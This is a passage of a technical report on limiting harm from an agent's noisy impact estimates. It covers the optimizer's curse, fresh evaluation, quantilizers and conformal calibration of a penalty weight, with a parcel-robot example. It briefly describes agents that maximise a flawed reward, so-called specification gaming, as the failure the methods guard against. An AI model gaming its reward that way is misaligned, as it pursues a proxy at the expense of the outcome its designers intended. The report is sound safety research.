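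| Correlation r | Error of the mean | Margin | Underestimate before the margin | Underestimate after the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 1.12 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 2.38 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.51 | 2.51 |

As the models' errors become more alike, the error of the mean grows and the margin shrinks. Models trained on the same data are likely to share many errors. If none of the parcel robot's models was trained on examples of glass breaking, they will all predict that a vase survives a knock. A blind spot in the impact measure is the extreme case, because every model correctly estimates a measure that leaves out the harm.

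### Fresh evaluation

An agent can avoid a biased forecast by choosing an action with one set of estimates and reporting its impact with another. It chooses the action â that scores best under the first set, Î₁, then reports Î₂(â), a new estimate whose error is independent of the errors in Î₁. Since Î₂ played no part in the choice, its error still averages zero for the chosen action, however many actions the agent compared.

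Double Q-learning applies this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. The agent keeps two value functions, using one to pick the best next action and the other to evaluate it. In the earlier example, where selection errors accumulated over a series of rooms, using two independent cost functions this way would reduce the average error to zero in every room.

When actions differ in impact, double estimation no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the lowest available impact. It correctly estimates the impact of the chosen action, which may be higher than the lowest. For costs, overestimating is at least the cautious error. In practice, two functions that learn from the same experience also share some errors. Guo and colleagues train their cost critics with double Q-learning but still add a term that raises predicted costs.

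Re-estimating the chosen action's impact with fresh data corrects the forecast, but if the agent always carries out that action anyway, it does exactly as much harm as before. The second estimate also needs extra data, and holding back existing data for it makes the choice worse. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 actions by estimated impact alone, where the true impacts have a spread of 1 and the estimates have a noise of 1. The chosen action is on average 1.77 units less harmful than the mean action. If the agent saves half its data for the second estimate, the noise in the first rises to √2 and the chosen action is on average only 1.45 units less harmful.

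*Cross-validation* is meant to reduce this loss by splitting the data several times, so that each part is used for evaluation once. According to *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, splitting the data into a few parts makes the result too pessimistic, because each decision uses less data. Leaving out one observation at a time largely avoids this, but with n observations the analyst has to solve n extra optimisation problems.

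The paper proposes calculating the bias and subtracting it instead. In an investment problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the goal was to minimise a measure of loss and risk. The uncorrected estimate was too low and the estimate from five-part cross-validation was too high, but the corrected estimate was close enough to identify the best setting. The analyst has to know the cost function and the decision rule. The calculation also relies on a smooth approximation, so it probably suits adjustable quantities, such as a robot's speed, better than a choice from a short list.

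#### Checking until an action passes

A second estimate is unbiased only if the agent doesn't use it to select an action. Suppose a robot's candidate routes all have a true impact of 10, and its second estimate of each route's impact has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The designer has the robot check routes one at a time and take the first one whose second estimate is below 7. The second estimate for that route is then more than 3 below its true impact.

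| Routes the robot may check | Chance that it takes one | Average second estimate of the route taken | True impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6.1 | 10 |
| 15 | 65% | 6.1 | 10 |
| 50 | 97% | 6.1 | 10 |

For routes that pass, the second estimate is on average 3.9 too low. If the robot may check only one route, it usually stays at home, so this error rarely matters. If it may check 50, it almost always finds one that passes, so the check no longer protects anyone. The designer can limit the number of checks, or have the robot estimate the accepted route's impact a third time and report that figure whatever it is. But if the robot also uses the third estimate to reject routes, the bias returns.

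#### A benchmark of two ways to split data

Splitting data helps only if the split separates the choice from its evaluation. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) compares two forms of splitting in a benchmark. The benchmark concerns organisations that can treat only a fraction of people, for example by sending an offer to the customers most likely to respond. The organisation learns a rule for choosing these people and then estimates the rule's value from the same data.

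The standard estimate combines a model's predicted outcomes with a correction based on people's actual outcomes. In eight simulated or partly simulated settings where the true effects were known, this estimate overstated the rule's value by 6% to 39%.

A common remedy is to predict each person's outcome with a model trained only on other people. Doing this without changing the rule made the bias 16% to 36% worse. The rule had favoured people whose recorded outcomes were good partly by chance. The original model had learned some of this luck, so its predictions were close to the recorded outcomes and the correction for the difference was small. The new model's predictions did not include the luck, so the correction added it back.

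Li's other approach learned the rule itself on one part of the data and evaluated it on the rest, which reduced the bias by 58% to 92%. Because each split produces a slightly different rule, the method measures how well the learning procedure works. When Li compared the result with the true value of the original rule, the method still removed 89% of the error in one dataset and 69% in another.

Seven of the eight settings used the same set of people, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The three datasets from real randomised trials showed no material overstatement. Li studied benefits instead of harms, but the explanation applies to both. A designer using an impact penalty would risk the same mistake by retraining the impact model on separate data and then checking the robot's existing choices against the old data.

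Blind spots in the impact measure remain unless the second evaluation uses a different method, such as having a person inspect the house after the delivery.

### Limited search with a quantilizer

A quantilizer picks an action at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution, instead of searching for the single best action. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market profit regardless of whether it causes a crash.

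The procedure has three steps:

1. The designer chooses a distribution of actions whose average harm is acceptable, such as the routes that human couriers take through similar houses.
2. The agent ranks these actions by its own score, for example U − λÎ.
3. It draws an action at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common each action is in the trusted distribution.

At q = 1 the agent simply imitates the couriers. As q approaches zero, it takes the best-scoring action that any courier might take.

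Let p(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that a quantilizer takes action a with a probability of at most p(a)/q. Because true impact cannot be negative, it follows that

average true impact ≤ Σₐ (p(a)/q) × I(a) = (average true impact of the trusted distribution) / q.

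This bound doesn't depend on the estimate Î, so it holds however noisy the estimates are. It also applies to harm that the impact measure misses, as long as actions drawn from the trusted distribution rarely cause that harm.

Suppose one courier route in 10,000 damages a gas pipe, which has a true impact of 1,000, and the rest are harmless. The average impact of a courier route is then 0.1. In the worst case, the robot's measure misses gas pipes, and the routes that damage them also get the highest scores. The table assumes that the scores are otherwise normally distributed.

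| Fraction q | Chance of damaging the pipe | Average true impact | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10 | 2.67 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 1,000 | 3.96 |

At q = 0.01, the robot damages the pipe once in 100 deliveries. Its average impact is 10, exactly 100 times the couriers' average, so the bound cannot be any tighter in this case. Reducing q to 0.0001 would improve the score by only 1.3 standard deviations but would make the accident certain.

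A quantilizer does not make the estimates more accurate. In the normal model with u, τ, σ and λ all equal to 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 underestimates the impact of its choice by 1.54 on average, and an agent that takes the best of 100 actions underestimates it by 1.45. These figures are close because both agents select about equally strongly. If the 100 actions are independent draws from the trusted distribution, the second agent's average impact, like the quantilizer's, is at most 100 times that of the distribution, since 100 draws make any action at most 100 times as likely to appear.

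#### How the guarantee can fail

The bound depends on the harm done by trusted behaviour, without subtracting hidden benefits. Suppose 99% of the couriers' routes have a hidden benefit worth 1, such as greeting a lonely resident, and 1% have a hidden harm worth 99. The hidden effects then average zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might select only the harmful routes and lose 99 each time. This loss matches the worst case in Carey's theorem for hidden effects with an upper limit.

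Carey credits Taylor with showing that a quantilizer gives the best possible guarantee when hidden effects can be arbitrarily bad but only limitedly good. If they can also be arbitrarily good, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and only pure imitation has one. Carey also shows that an agent can do unlimited damage if it ever takes actions that the trusted distribution never includes. Adding an imitation term to the score does not prevent this, because a high enough task score can outweigh it.

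A quantilizer cannot choose a useful action that is absent from the trusted distribution. The bound also weakens if the agent makes several choices in sequence. If it draws each of three steps separately with q = 0.01, a harmful combination of steps can become a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. To limit the factor to 100, the agent must rank and draw whole plans.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward. In one, the reward was how far a hopping robot leaned forward, but the real goal was to keep hopping and move forward. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human demonstrations, while the comparison agents maximised the flawed reward. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real goal than the maximisers.

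The quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A small q also leaves few demonstrations to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations is about four games.

### Adjusting the penalty weight after observed harm

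A designer can also have the agent adjust λ by trial and error, raising it after the agent causes harm and lowering it after the agent causes none. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proves that a simple rule of this kind controls the average rate of harm, even if the agent's predictions are poor and its surroundings change unpredictably. In the paper, a larger λ makes the agent bolder, so its rule adjusts λ in the opposite direction.

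After decision t, someone measures the harm as a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1. The agent then updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where α is the highest average loss that the designer accepts and η is the step size. Suppose a loss of 1 means that the parcel robot broke something, α is 0.01 and η is 0.5. Each accident raises λ by 0.495 and each harmless delivery lowers it by 0.005, so 99 harmless deliveries cancel one accident.

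The proof requires a safe level λ_safe. If λ stays at or above this level for K decisions in a row, the average loss over those decisions must be no more than α. The bound then follows in three steps:

1. Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss over t decisions equals α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₁)/(ηt).
2. The weight λ can never exceed λ_safe + Kη. It rises by at most η per decision, and after K decisions above the safe level it can be no higher than it was before them.
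3. The average loss is therefore at most α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K)/t.

If λ starts at 1, the safe level is 11 and K is 1, the last term is 21/t. This guarantees that the robot breaks something in at most 22% of its first 100 deliveries, 3.1% of its first 1,000 and 1.2% of its first 10,000.

This rule needs no estimate of the noise, and the optimizer's curse doesn't affect the bound. In the earlier example where useful actions were more harmful, a designer who watched only the logged impact stopped raising λ too soon. The designer would have seen from the observed harm that λ was still too low.

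Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that had to find its way through recordings of pedestrians. The robot received a penalty for going near people, and the rule adjusted the weight on this penalty to keep an average distance of at least two metres. The robot reached its goal faster than one that used a standard method to draw safety zones around people's predicted positions. But when the step size was close to zero, the penalty had almost no effect and the robot collided with people.

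*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies this kind of calibration to a penalty modelled on AUP but based on ratings from several overseers instead of attainable values.

#### Rare and unseen harm

The theorem limits the average loss, so it gives little assurance against rare disasters. Suppose a loss of 1 now stands for a fire that costs €100,000, and smaller damage counts in proportion. To limit average damage to €5 per delivery, the designer must set α to 0.00005. If the other settings stay the same, the bound after 10,000 deliveries is 0.00215, or €215 per delivery, which would allow 21 fires over those deliveries.

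The rule also raises λ only after harm has occurred, and it lowers λ during a long safe period. In the first example, 200 harmless deliveries in a row would reduce λ from 1 to zero. The designer can set a minimum for λ without weakening the bound, because a weight higher than the rule prescribes cannot worsen the total in the proof. But the minimum protects against a harm only if a penalty at that level is enough to prevent it.

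A designer with a simulator or past data can choose λ before the agent acts. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version for n test cases that resemble the next real one, where a higher λ never increases the loss. In this report's terms, the designer takes the lowest λ whose average loss in the tests is at most

α − (1 − α)/n.

The expected loss in the next case is then no more than α. If each loss is either 0 or 1, a limit of 1% requires at least 99 test cases without any harm, and a limit of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999. The designer must also know what the agent would have done at each value of λ and how much harm it would have caused.

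Blind spots can make calibration fail in two ways. If nobody notices the harm, the loss is zero and λ falls. If people notice it, λ rises, but the penalty for an action with an estimated impact of zero is still zero. The robot would give up more and more harmless deliveries while still frightening the child. No safe level of λ exists in this case, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Which errors each method addresses

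| Method | Equal noise | Unequal noise | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | Raises every estimate equally, which changes only the comparison with inaction or a cap | Steers the agent away from actions it knows little about, if the models disagree about them | No protection, because the models agree |
| Fresh evaluation | Removes the average error from the forecast but does not improve the choice | Gives an unbiased forecast, but the agent still favours noisy actions | No protection if both estimates use the same measure |
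| Quantilizer | Leaves the forecast too low but limits average harm to 1/q times that of trusted behaviour | Makes a noisy action at most 1/q times as likely as in trusted behaviour | Limits average harm to 1/q times that of trusted behaviour |
| Calibration of λ | Limits the long-run average of observed harm, if a high enough λ is safe | Gives the same limit, but raises the penalty weight for well-understood actions too | Works only if people observe the harm and a higher λ prevents it |
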